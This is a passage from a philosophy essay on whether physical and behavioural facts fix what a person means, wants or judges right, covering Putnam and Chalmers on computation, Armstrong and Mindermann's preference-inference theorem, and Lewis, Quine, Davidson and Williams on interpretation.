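Quus is a philosopher's invention, but these cases come from ordinary life. Many people think that exhaustion reduces what others can ask of them, and some worry that the sight of distress makes them forget their obligations. Warren's definition of a normal situation excludes exhaustion, so it would rule out the answers people give when tired. This is reasonable in arithmetic, because we can all see that tired people get sums wrong. But we can't check in the same way that tired people misjudge promises unless we already know which answers are right.

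The researchers have better evidence than the two answers. They might find that when Ana is tired she fails to notice that the stranger is bleeding, though she considers bleeding important whether or not she is tired. In that case, the tired answer looks like a mistake. Or they might find that she notices everything, considers how little strength she has left, and concludes that she is excused, which makes the second rule look more likely.

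Evidence about how Ana reached an answer can count strongly against some readings of it, so the argument's third premise is less sweeping than the quus example suggests. But to use this evidence, the researchers need a principle, such as that an answer is mistaken if the person reached it without noticing something they care about. This principle is plausible, but it is a normative assumption, and the program doesn't contain it merely because Ana's answers often fit it.

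### Whether a brain fixes which program it runs

So far the researchers have assumed that Ana's brain runs one program and not another. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a simple kind of program with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving from each state to the next. If he was right, the evidence from inside Ana's brain would be worthless, because the researchers could find any inner workings they wanted.

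His construction is easy to apply to a cup of cooling coffee. One program alternates between two states (A and B), and another cycles through three states (P, Q and R).

| Time | Temperature of the coffee | Two-state program | Three-state program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 80°C | A | P |
| 12:01 | 78°C | B | Q |
| 12:02 | 76°C | A | R |
| 12:03 | 74°C | B | P |

If A means being at 80°C or 76°C, and B means being at 78°C or 74°C, then over these three minutes the coffee goes from A to B, back to A and on to B, as the first program requires. If instead P means being at 80°C or 74°C, Q means 78°C and R means 76°C, the same coffee has run the second program. Putnam used an object's complete physical state instead of its temperature, and argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same complete state twice. This guarantees that there are always enough different states to match to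 a program's steps.

Putnam made a weaker claim about programs with inputs and outputs. An object must have the right inputs and outputs to run such a program, but if it does, it also runs every other program that shares them. On this view, the researchers would know what Ana says in each situation, but all accounts of how she reaches those answers would be equally true, provided they predict the same answers.

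A few years later, John Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall matched the program's structure. He said a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude walls, but he thought the deeper problem was that nothing is a computation until an observer treats it as one.

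In the 1990s, David Chalmers gave a stricter definition, under which a system runs a program only if it would also have followed the program's rules had things gone differently. The coffee mapping covers only what the coffee did between 12:00 and 12:03. If the cup had started at 79°C, it would have been in none of the states in the table, and the mapping gives no reason to expect it to behave like either program.

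Chalmers found that this requirement was not enough. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it can meet the requirement for any automaton without inputs, because each step of each possible run can be matched to a different combination of clock reading and dial setting. He therefore added a requirement about structure. A realistic program's state has many components, like the entries in a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do in the program.

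Suppose a small program has one component for whether Ana remembers a promise, one for whether she sees somebody in trouble, and one for her verdict. The researchers must find three parts of her brain that correspond to these. If they switch off the second part and leave the first alone, the third must change as the program specifies. A cup of coffee has no such parts. Warming one side does not produce the changes elsewhere that the program requires. For a program with millions of components, the chance that a wall would satisfy all the conditions is negligible. *Computational Implementation* (2016) answers Putnam and Searle differently, holding that a physical system runs a program by conforming to the program's instructions.

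Chalmers's reply is convincing against the coffee and the wall. It doesn't show that each system runs only one program, and Chalmers never claimed that it did. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high can be described as computing either of two functions. If high stands for "true", it computes "and". If high stands for "false", it computes "or", because it gives "false" only when both inputs are "false". Both descriptions satisfy every condition about what would have happened. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir uses such cases, where one system implements several computations at once, to argue that what a system's states represent helps determine which computational states they are.

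Whether the researchers label a high voltage "true" or "false", they can agree on how each part of Ana's brain affects the others, and their simulation will behave the same way. Her brain may therefore fix the program, at least apart from the choice of labels.

But a program detailed enough to predict everything Ana does must also predict her tired answers. It includes the effects of a night shift as well as those of a promise, so her brain never departs from it and none of her answers counts as an error. To find errors, the researchers need a simpler program that leaves some of these effects out and that her brain follows only imperfectly. Kripke made a similar argument against the view that the mind is a computer program. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) traces it from a footnote in Kripke's book to unpublished lectures. Any physical machine realises an abstract program imperfectly,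 since it may break down, and we can call something a breakdown only if we already know which program the machine is supposed to follow. Several simpler programs fit Ana's brain approximately, including one for each of the three rules about strangers and promises, and which of her answers count as breakdowns depends on which program we choose.

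## A formal result: the same behaviour fits opposite values

Deciding whether Ana's tired answers are mistakes is hard because the observer doesn't know which rule she is trying to follow. The same difficulty arises with what people want. If a man eats cake every afternoon and regrets it every evening, he may want the cake, or he may want to resist it and fail. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot answer such a question from any amount of behaviour without also assuming something about how rational the person is. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods by which machines infer what people want from what they do, but the result applies to human observers too.

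### Policies, rewards and planners

A policy, π, specifies what a person does in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much the person wants it. A planner, p, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents everything between wanting and doing, including skill, bias and exhaustion. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if p(R) = π, which means that someone whose wants were described by R and who planned according to p would do exactly what this person does.

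Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, as the researchers do with Ana, so the observer would learn nothing from watching further.

The basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A sceptic about wants can therefore attribute any want to Ana and explain any mismatch with her behaviour by her planner, just as Kripke's sceptic could say that she had always meant quus.

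For example, Ana's canteen offers her fruit or cake twice a day. She always takes the fruit after lunch and the cake in the late afternoon. The five pairs below predict those choices.

| Planner | Rewards after lunch | Rewards in the late afternoon | What Ana wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake 1 | Fruit after lunch, cake later |
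| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | fruit −1, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake −1 | Cake after lunch, fruit later |
| Indifferent: takes fruit, then cake, whatever the rewards | fruit 0, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake 0 | Nothing |
| Weak-willed: takes the higher reward after lunch, but cake when hungry | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 1, cake 0 | Fruit both times |
| Self-conscious: takes fruit when colleagues are watching after lunch, and the higher reward later | fruit 0, cake 1 | fruit 0, cake 1 | Cake both times |

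The differences matter to anyone who wants to do Ana a favour. If the weak-willed reading is true, she gets a total reward of 2 from a friend who brings her fruit twice, 1 from a friend who copies her own choices, and 0 from a friend who accepts the self-conscious reading and brings her cake twice.

An observer who begins with no view about Ana's planner learns nothing about her wants from her choices. Suppose that on each of the two occasions Ana prefers one option to the other. There are then four possible patterns of wants and four possible patterns of choice. A planner assigns a pattern of choice to each pattern of wants, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners, and 1,024 pairs of a planner with a pattern of wants. Seeing what Ana chooses eliminates three-quarters of the pairs. The 256 that remain include 64 for each pattern of wants, so as many planners fit her wanting fruit both times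 as fit her wanting cake both times.

Asking her doesn't help, because her policy already includes her answer. If she says, "I wish I hadn't had that cake," she is being honest on the weak-willed reading and trying again to impress her colleagues on the self-conscious one.

People do behave rather like Ana. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars than workers who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of ordering seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week. But as Infante and colleagues point out, we cannot tell from this inconsistency whether choosing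 the apple or choosing the Mars bar is the mistake.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. The paper's surprising result is that this preference doesn't rule out the anti-rational Ana.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's whole policy is a million characters long. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because anyone who has the pair can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. The simplest possible pair is therefore about a million characters long, and three rather absurd pairs come close to that length:

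- The indifferent planner follows the policy regardless, and the reward is 0 for everything.
- The rational planner takes the action with the highest reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.
- The anti-rational planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

Each of these is the million-character program plus a few short instructions.

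The exact theorem puts a condition on the programming language, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The constant c is the largest difference in length that counts as small. A language is c-reasonable if converting any pair into one of the three above, or reversing the signs of both its parts, never adds more than c to the length of the shortest program. In a c-reasonable language, the shortest program for each of the three pairs is at most c longer than the one for the simplest pair compatible with the policy.

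The same condition also implies that opposite values can explain the same behaviour almost equally simply. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. If (p, R) fits a person's behaviour π, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits it too, and the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c. If the best account of Ana is that she wants fruit and sometimes gives in to hunger, an almost equally simple account is that she wants to avoid fruit and is very bad at avoiding it.

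The condition excludes some languages, such as one invented to represent the sensible pair with the single symbol "0" and to need enormous programs for all the others. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but the conversions involve only operations such as finding the largest number in a list or adding a minus sign, which are short in any ordinary programming language. If the razor penalises slow programs as well as long ones, the result still holds for the indifferent planner, and it holds for the other two if a planner may read the code that computes the rewards.

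Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible pair has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgments of rationality vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes changed their minds about which choice in a famous gambling puzzle was rational after hearing arguments about it. Finally, despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour.

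These reasons are weaker than the theorem. A program that predicts what Ana will pay for chocolate must include the effect of the digits, so this complexity belongs to her policy as well as to the sensible pair. If her brain produces behaviour by consulting wants and planning how to satisfy them, the shortest program for her behaviour might do the same, and the sensible pair might be the simplest of all. But even then its opposite would be only slightly longer, by an amount that depends on the programming language, and such a small difference is a poor basis for deciding whether Ana likes fruit.

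### Looking inside

The theorem uses only behaviour as data, so it does not show that a complete description of Ana's mind, including its inner workings, leaves open what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what the inner workings could add. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. She loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, and the better hand wins the money, or she can fold and let Bob have it. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and thinks, based on his confidence, that he will beat her. These two wants are opposites in this situation, and either one explains the call.

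We could work out which is right from her algorithm. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below a half. An observer can tell these versions apart from the code, but not from the call alone.

But the observer can do this only by knowing that a certain variable represents the chance of winning. The variables in the example code have helpful names, which the signals in a brain lack. Suppose the researchers find a signal in Ana's brain for each option on the counter, and that she always takes the option with the stronger signal. They could say that the signal measures how much she wants an option and that she takes what she wants most, or that it measures how much she wants to avoid an option and that she takes what she wants least. The wiring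 is the same on both readings, just as one circuit could compute "and" or "or" depending on whether a high voltage stands for true or false.

Armstrong has argued that an agent's full algorithm does not always determine its values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that keeps pressing button B(0) until an outsider presses button X, then keeps pressing B(1) until the outsider presses X again, and so on. The agent may value pressing B(0), in which case X works like coercive brain surgery. It may value pressing B(1), in which case X releases it from a tiresome obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing. We know everything the agent does and why, but this knowledge doesn't favour any of these readings over the others.

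The example proves that some complete algorithms don't fix what an agent wants. It is less persuasive about people, because the button-presser is so simple that the natural conclusion is that it doesn't want anything. Ana's signal has connections that the button-presser lacks. It may rise when she remembers enjoying something and fall when she remembers being sick, and it may affect whether she smiles, complains or comes back for more. Someone who reads the signal as aversion must also reinterpret all of these connections. That is possible, but each reinterpretation makes it harder to see why the signal should count as aversion.

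A LessWrong user called Veedrac defended the ordinary reading with an analogy. Someone can choose a temperature scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, but this doesn't show that nothing is really hotter than anything else. Likewise, Veedrac argued, preferences aren't shown to be subjective just because many mathematical models can represent them. Armstrong takes the opposite view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He holds that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that an observer chooses for some purpose, rather than a fact about the agent. They feel like a fact because evolution gave humans similar machinery for empathy, so we tend to interpret one another in the same way. An outsider without that machinery could predict everything we do and conclude that we are perfectly rational, and in Armstrong's view it would not be wrong.

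The theorem shows that nobody can derive a person's wants from their behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone, which supports a version of the missing-premise thesis for wants. Armstrong's further view that there is no fact to find corresponds to the open-content thesis, and he needs a separate argument for it. Veedrac can accept the proof and still say that the outsider has failed to notice something true about us.

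Even if the sign of the signal is clear, the researchers may have too many candidates for what Ana wants. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* lists several ways people treat things as valuable: they choose them, desire them, judge them good, learn to associate them with reward, and respond to some of them as rewarding from birth. These can conflict. Ana may choose cake, desire it, judge that she shouldn't eat it, and have an inborn response to sugar but none to cake as such. Butlin adds that humans seem to learn values through several systems, which might not share one reward function. A complete description would include all of these states but would not specify which of them an observer should count as what she really wants.

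### Labels from human judgment

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring wants is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and lapses all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must rely on shared assumptions that observation and simplicity alone do not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

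Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare such assumptions to labels. A program can sort a million photographs into groups without help, but somebody has to label a few before it can identify which group contains the cats. Similarly, an observer needs some labelled examples of human wants. One of their examples is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. People don't normally bother to state such assumptions, and programmers may build them into their code without noticing, thinking they are correcting obvious errors.

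Other labels are more contentious. Gorman and Armstrong mention the assumptions that moral values matter more than tastes and that an idealised version of someone's preferences should leave out unconscious prejudices. The second assumption could be false of a particular person, who might decide to keep a prejudice after learning of it. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list of the necessary assumptions would be far too complex to write by hand.

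Assumptions about how a person learns or chooses can also add a lot of information. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner that is only guaranteed to do about as well, in the long run, as the best strategy it could have followed. An observer can find out which action this learner prefers in each situation, but cannot in general find out how it ranks the others. If the observer also assumes that the learner makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a specific formula, the observer can use those mistakes to estimate the whole reward function. Humans don't fit that formula exactly, so an observer who relies on it may get a precise but wrong estimate.

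### Whether values have a structure of their own

Even a few labels might be enough if a person's wants depend on one another in an orderly way, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues they do in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never met the cousin or seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions. He infers this from other things almost everybody wants, such as not being hurt.

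The inference works because people want many things as a means to something else. In de Font-Reaulx's main example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. The vaccination's value to her is the value she expects if she has it minus the value she expects if she doesn't. Suppose she values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. She then expects −0.5 with the vaccination and −2 without it, so the vaccination is worth 1.5 to her. An observer who knows how much she dislikes flu and what she believes about vaccines can calculate this before she faces the choice. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that brains do roughly this kind of computation.

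This is a good answer to the worry that human wants are too numerous and varied to learn one at a time, but it still needs a normative assumption, because the calculation also works with the signs reversed. If Miriam gives flu a value of +10, the vaccination is worth −1.5 to her, and she will book an appointment if she is anti-rational and takes whatever she wants least. Reversing the signs preserves every connection between her wants. To rule out an anti-rational Miriam, de Font-Reaulx assumes that people generally try to get what they want. This is a premise about rationality, though almost everybody would grant it and it may be part of the meaning of "want".

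*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) responds to Armstrong and Mindermann by proposing a richer premise. The observer would assume that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. This would explain many apparent irrationalities. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. The observer would also give more weight to decisions that people have thought about longer. Nobody saves effort by deliberately pursuing the worst option, so the premise counts strongly against the anti-rational Ana. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that its appeal is partly normative, because it tries to make sense of people as rational creatures.

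### Whether preferences are the right thing to infer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a reward function is the wrong place to look for a person's values. A preference only ranks one option above another. It leaves out the person's reasons for that ranking, which draw on concepts such as honesty, beauty and helpfulness. In their proposed model, a person evaluates the options under several such concepts, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails, and neither option comes out better.

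Ana's problem fits this model better than the canteen does. Her promise counts in favour of walking on, and the stranger's need counts in favour of stopping. A reward function that assigns 0.6 to stopping and 0.4 to walking on contains neither consideration. If the description of her situation covers only the present moment, the function cannot take her promise into account. In a new case, such as a promise to someone who has since died, her reasons are a better guide than the two numbers.

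Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone may rank a career above relationships out of ambition or out of fear of disappointing a parent, and the ranking is the same in both cases. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a person's choice might also express a passing whim or a misunderstanding of the options. Yet inferring values from preferences is standard practice in AI research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) surveys papers and reports that 90% treat values as measurable, usually through preferences, although most do not define what a value is.

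Economists have tried to repair preferences by working out what people would choose if they reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues object that this treats everyone as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining how the inner agent is supposed to think. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that the repair doesn't require an inner agent, and bases it on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together. This makes the repair less mysterious, but coherence alone still doesn't determine whether the workers should settle on apples or Mars bars. Edelman and colleagues object more generally that every such repair needs a view about what counts as full information or undue influence, which the preferences themselves do not supply.

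Reasons may be a better target than preferences, but they also need interpreting. The researchers would have to show that a pattern in Ana's brain is the thought that she promised, and that she treats it as a reason and not just a nagging discomfort.

### Wanting and asking what is right

Even if the researchers overcame all of this and learned exactly what Ana wants, they would still not know what she is asking. She might know that she wants to stop and help, yet wonder whether it is right. People sometimes want to do what they believe is wrong, which would make no sense if "right" meant "what I most want".

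De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts and separates them from the question of what would make them correct. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), he imagines a man called Kurt who tries to make everything as holy as possible. We could explain all of Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx calls whether anything makes Kurt's valuations accurate "a further question". Ana's question about her promise is of the same kind.

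If one of her wants is to do what is right, her reward function gives a high number to right actions, and the researchers still need to know which actions those are. They can't just list whatever she chooses when she is trying to be good, because the list would include her mistakes.

Although the theorem is about wants, its proof carries over to moral judgments. A standard of correctness replaces the reward function, and the process that leads Ana from the standard to her verdicts, mistakes included, replaces the planner. For any standard and any set of verdicts, some process connects them, because a process can ignore the standard. The three rules that fit Ana's rested and tired answers are three such pairs of standard and process. On another pair, every moral verdict she has ever given is wrong. This formally supports the premise that many standards fit the same doings, at least when the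 doings are only outputs.

Moral verdicts are harder to label than wants. When people label wants, they can rely on winces, smiles and red faces, which usually go with wanting or not wanting something. No expression reliably goes with judging correctly, since people can be calm and confident about a badly mistaken moral view. Someone who labels Ana's verdicts as right or wrong must therefore use their own moral views or find a general principle about how words and thoughts get their content.

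## Theories that derive meaning from physical facts

Several philosophers have proposed general principles of this kind. If one is correct, the argument that somebody must supply the standard for Ana's question fails at its fourth premise, because the principle and the physical facts would together determine one standard. Lewis's proposal fits her case most closely. He started from all the physical facts about a person he called Karl and asked which principles lead from them to what Karl believes, desires and means.

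### Lewis's constraints

Lewis thought everybody already knew the principles, because they are the platitudes by which people make sense of one another. He listed six, which a correct interpretation of Karl should satisfy as well as possible:

- **Charity:** Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- **Rationalisation:** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does.
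- **Truthfulness:** Karl and the people he talks to try to utter sentences only when they are true, and expect this of one another.
- **Generativity:** A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
- **Manifestation:** The sentences Karl is disposed to utter normally express things he believes.
- **Triangle:** Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we report them in his language or in ours.

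The crudest version of charity gives Karl the interpreter's own beliefs and desires. Lewis preferred one that takes Karl's life into account. If everybody Karl knew had told him that whales were fish, we should credit him with that belief, because we would have held it in his place. More exactly, a single method of learning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. A single set of basic values should also yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his.

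Lewis hoped to make rationalisation precise with decision theory. Of all the things Karl could do with his body at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values Karl puts on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by how likely he thinks that outcome is. His behaviour has to be described in purely physical terms, such as the path his fingers take, because saying that he is signing a cheque already credits him with an intention.

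These two principles exclude the more absurd explanations of Ana's snacks. Rationalisation rules out the anti-rational explanation, on which she always takes what she wants least. Charity counts against the explanation that she wants only to make exactly the movements she makes, since nobody ought to want that. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is therefore no objection to Lewis, because they proved that an observer needs assumptions beyond behaviour and simplicity, and Lewis had provided some.

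Lewis was inclined to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as just more physical movement, and only then to assign meanings to his sentences. Suppose Karl and his companions want to say "Ionlay!" only when a lion is present, and each comes to believe that a lion is present when they hear it. If they also expect this of one another, the sentence means that a lion is present.

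This order of work is hard to apply to the word "right". The researchers could recognise a belief about a lion without knowing a word of Karl's language, because he would run away. They would also have to recognise Ana's thought that stopping is right from her behaviour, before they could use her word for it. But if she stops, a wish to see the stranger safe explains this just as well. They might learn more from what she does afterwards, such as whether she criticises people who walked past.

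### Rabbits and emeralds

More than one interpretation might satisfy the constraints, and Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translation always leaves such a choice. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit". Tests confirm that people assent to "Gavagai?" when they see a rabbit and dissent when they don't. But an undetached part of a rabbit and a rabbit stage, meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life, are also in view whenever a rabbit is, so the word could apply to any of the three.

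Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of it and a stage of it, so pointing can't settle which of these "gavagai" means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "is the same as". A rival who translates that phrase as "is a stage of the same animal as" can accept all the same answers. Quine's conclusion applies the open-content thesis to the whole of language. He held that two translators could write manuals that fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and yet contradict each other, and that there would be no "objective matter to be right or wrong about".

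Quine used much less evidence than a complete description contains. He considered only how people would respond to various stimulations. He thought it inappropriate to look inside their heads, because he was studying a shared language and each person's nerves are wired differently. He discussed the objection that a bilingual person's brain must contain the correct translation. He granted that it may contain a way of pairing the two languages' sentences, but replied that another bilingual could pair them differently and still speak each language in exactly the same way.

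This reply leaves out other possible evidence from the brain. The researchers might find that Ana's visual system tracks a rabbit as a single object when it passes behind a tree, which seems a reason to think that her word refers to rabbits rather than slices of them. A follower of Quine could still describe this as tracking a series of slices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine later claimed that even the whole truth about nature does not determine a single correct translation.

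In 1974 Lewis conceded that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave some freedom in assigning meanings to the words. He also expected indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he would not accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly while giving Karl different beliefs and desires, or his sentences different truth conditions. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

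The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams described the same choice in *The Nature of Representation*, a 2015 Imperfect Cognitions interview. When a crazy interpretation meets every known constraint, his first instinct is to look for a missing constraint, but he said we could instead accept that content is less definite than we thought. Lewis's position is reasonable if we are more confident that people have definite beliefs than that our list of constraints is complete. Most of us are that confident about beliefs about rabbits, but someone could share this confidence and still suspect that "right" has no single meaning.

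"Gavagai" is true on the same occasions whether it refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts. Davidson described an indeterminacy that does affect whether sentences are true. He held that people accept a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so an interpreter has to work out both at once. Under his version of charity, the interpreter should do this in the way that makes the speaker's behaviour as intelligible as possible.

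Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Davidson. We could say that she means green by "blue" and has a true belief about emeralds, or that she means blue and has a false one. Davidson thought that nothing in the world determines which interpretation to choose, and that we need only pick one and use it consistently, as with Fahrenheit or Celsius. He did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning, since both temperature scales describe something real.

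The comparison with temperature is less reassuring in Ana's case. Suppose she calls a white lie "right" and the interpreter thinks the lie was wrong. She may mean "kind" and have said something true, or she may mean "right" and be mistaken. The difference matters when she wonders whether to tell another lie. She can find out whether it would be kind by learning how the other person would feel, but that may not be enough to tell her whether it would be right. If nothing settled which she meant, her question would have no single standard of correctness.

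### Where the constraints come from

Lewis thought his principles were part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. If he was right, someone who applies them to Ana adds no more to the facts than someone who counts the sides of a figure before calling it a triangle. But if the principles were only habits that interpreters happen to have, the physical facts about Ana would fix what she means only relative to those habits, and the argument for an interpreter would survive.

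Rawling describes Davidson's constraints in similar terms, as constraints we must respect to interpret another being as a speaker at all. But Rawling also thinks that nobody could do this from scratch. Philosophers still disagree about whether such principles are strong enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's result about decision theory suggests that they are not, but *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) defends Lewis and attributes several common objections to misunderstandings of his theory.

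Charity is the hardest of the six principles to accept as a mere definition. Lewis expected interpreters to go by their own view of what Karl ought to want. He imagined someone objecting that this is only our opinion, and answered, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a good answer for someone who has to interpret Karl in practice, but it doesn't explain what makes it true that Karl has one desire and not another.

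Suppose one team of researchers thinks loyalty matters most and another thinks relieving suffering matters most. Each applies the principle of charity using its own values, and they reach different conclusions about what Ana wants. If both are correct, what she wants depends on who is interpreting her. If charity instead refers to values that most people share, either team can be wrong, but the facts that fix Ana's desires then include facts about other people.

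In his postscripts, Lewis brought in other people for a different reason. He used the example of a Texas Instruments calculator, the 58C, in which a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. In a defective unit, that state has different effects. Nothing about that unit alone would justify reading the state as that number, but Lewis thought we should still read it that way because that is what the state is in 58Cs generally. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that counts as desiring fame in human beings, even if it has odd effects in him.

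Some of Ana's answers could then be mistakes, since her brain could depart from what is normal for her kind. But the researchers would have to decide which kind to compare her with. Lewis admitted that it may be unclear whether to use a broader or a narrower kind, and that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the choices give conflicting results. The conflict could be serious for "right", because people in Ana's town may use the word differently from English speakers in general.

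### Making the person reasonable

In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams proposes that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which they respond best to the good reasons there are for believing and doing things. This version of charity doesn't depend on the interpreter's opinions, so an interpreter who is wrong about reasons will get the person wrong.

Williams thinks we need something this strong because merely coherent beliefs and desires are too easy to find. Lewis had shown how to alter any sensible interpretation of a person so that they have no opinions or wishes about anything outside a bubble of space and time around them, while their actions remain just as coherent. Coherence also permits wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake. Williams objects to these interpretations because people have no good reason to want mud in that way, or to be indifferent to everything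 outside the bubble.

Williams applies the theory to Sally, who has a concept, W, with a particular role in her thinking. She blames people for acts she judges to be W, unless she sees an excuse, and doesn't blame them for acts she judges not to be W. When she learns that Harry cheated in his exams, she judges that this was W and blames him. Sally is also a utilitarian, who believes that an act is W whenever another act would have produced more pleasure. For illustration, Williams supposes that utilitarianism is false and that Immanuel Kant was right that wrong acts are those that violate the categorical imperative, which forbids acting on a principle one could not will everybody to follow.

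If W means "fails to produce the most pleasure", Sally's theory about W is true, but she blames people for something that doesn't merit blame. If W means "wrong", her blame makes sense, and her utilitarianism is a mistaken view she reached by thinking carefully and discussing the question with people she trusts. The second interpretation makes her more reasonable, so Williams concludes that W means "wrong". This supports Dai's view of the man who announced that "wrong" meant "forbidden by Yahweh".

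Williams contrasts Sally with Suzy, who also blames people for W acts but hasn't reasoned her way to utilitarianism. Suzy moves directly from "this doesn't produce the most pleasure" to "this is W", and this step is a basic and unshakeable feature of her thinking. No interpretation makes her entirely reasonable. If W means "wrong", she has no good grounds for her judgments, and if it means "fails to produce the most pleasure", she has no good grounds for her blame. Williams accepts that Suzy's concept doesn't determinately mean "wrong". Sally and Suzy could give the same verdicts and blame the same people, so a record of their behaviour might not distinguish them, but a complete description of their minds would.

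Ana's researchers could use this method without knowing which acts are wrong. They would need to assume that a reasonable person blames people for unexcused wrongdoing, and that no feature justifies blame directly unless it entails wrongness. Neither assumption implies that breaking a promise is wrong, so they could work out what Ana is asking without being able to answer her. But both assumptions can be disputed. Williams also assumes that moral reasons apply to everyone, whatever their aims. If they apply only to people with a certain aim, his argument works only for those people.

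In a summary of his book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) calls facts about when beliefs and actions are justified "a new ingredient", over and above the physical facts. His theory therefore supports the missing-premise thesis, and the premise it adds is openly normative. But the physical facts may still fix what Ana means. If the basic truths about reasons could not have been different, then the interpretation that makes one person most reasonable would do the same for anyone who matched her in every physical respect, including surroundings.

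Whether this leaves a role for an interpreter depends on what truths about reasons are. Williams's argument is neutral about the nature of wrongness, and he allows for an expressivist account of wrongness. If calling something a good reason only expresses the speaker's commitments, the researchers would rely on their own commitments when applying his theory to Ana. Siantonas (2023) proposes a rival theory, on which the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person best disposed to know things. To apply it to "right", the researchers would need a view about what moral knowledge requires, which is no less contentious.

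### Causes and functions

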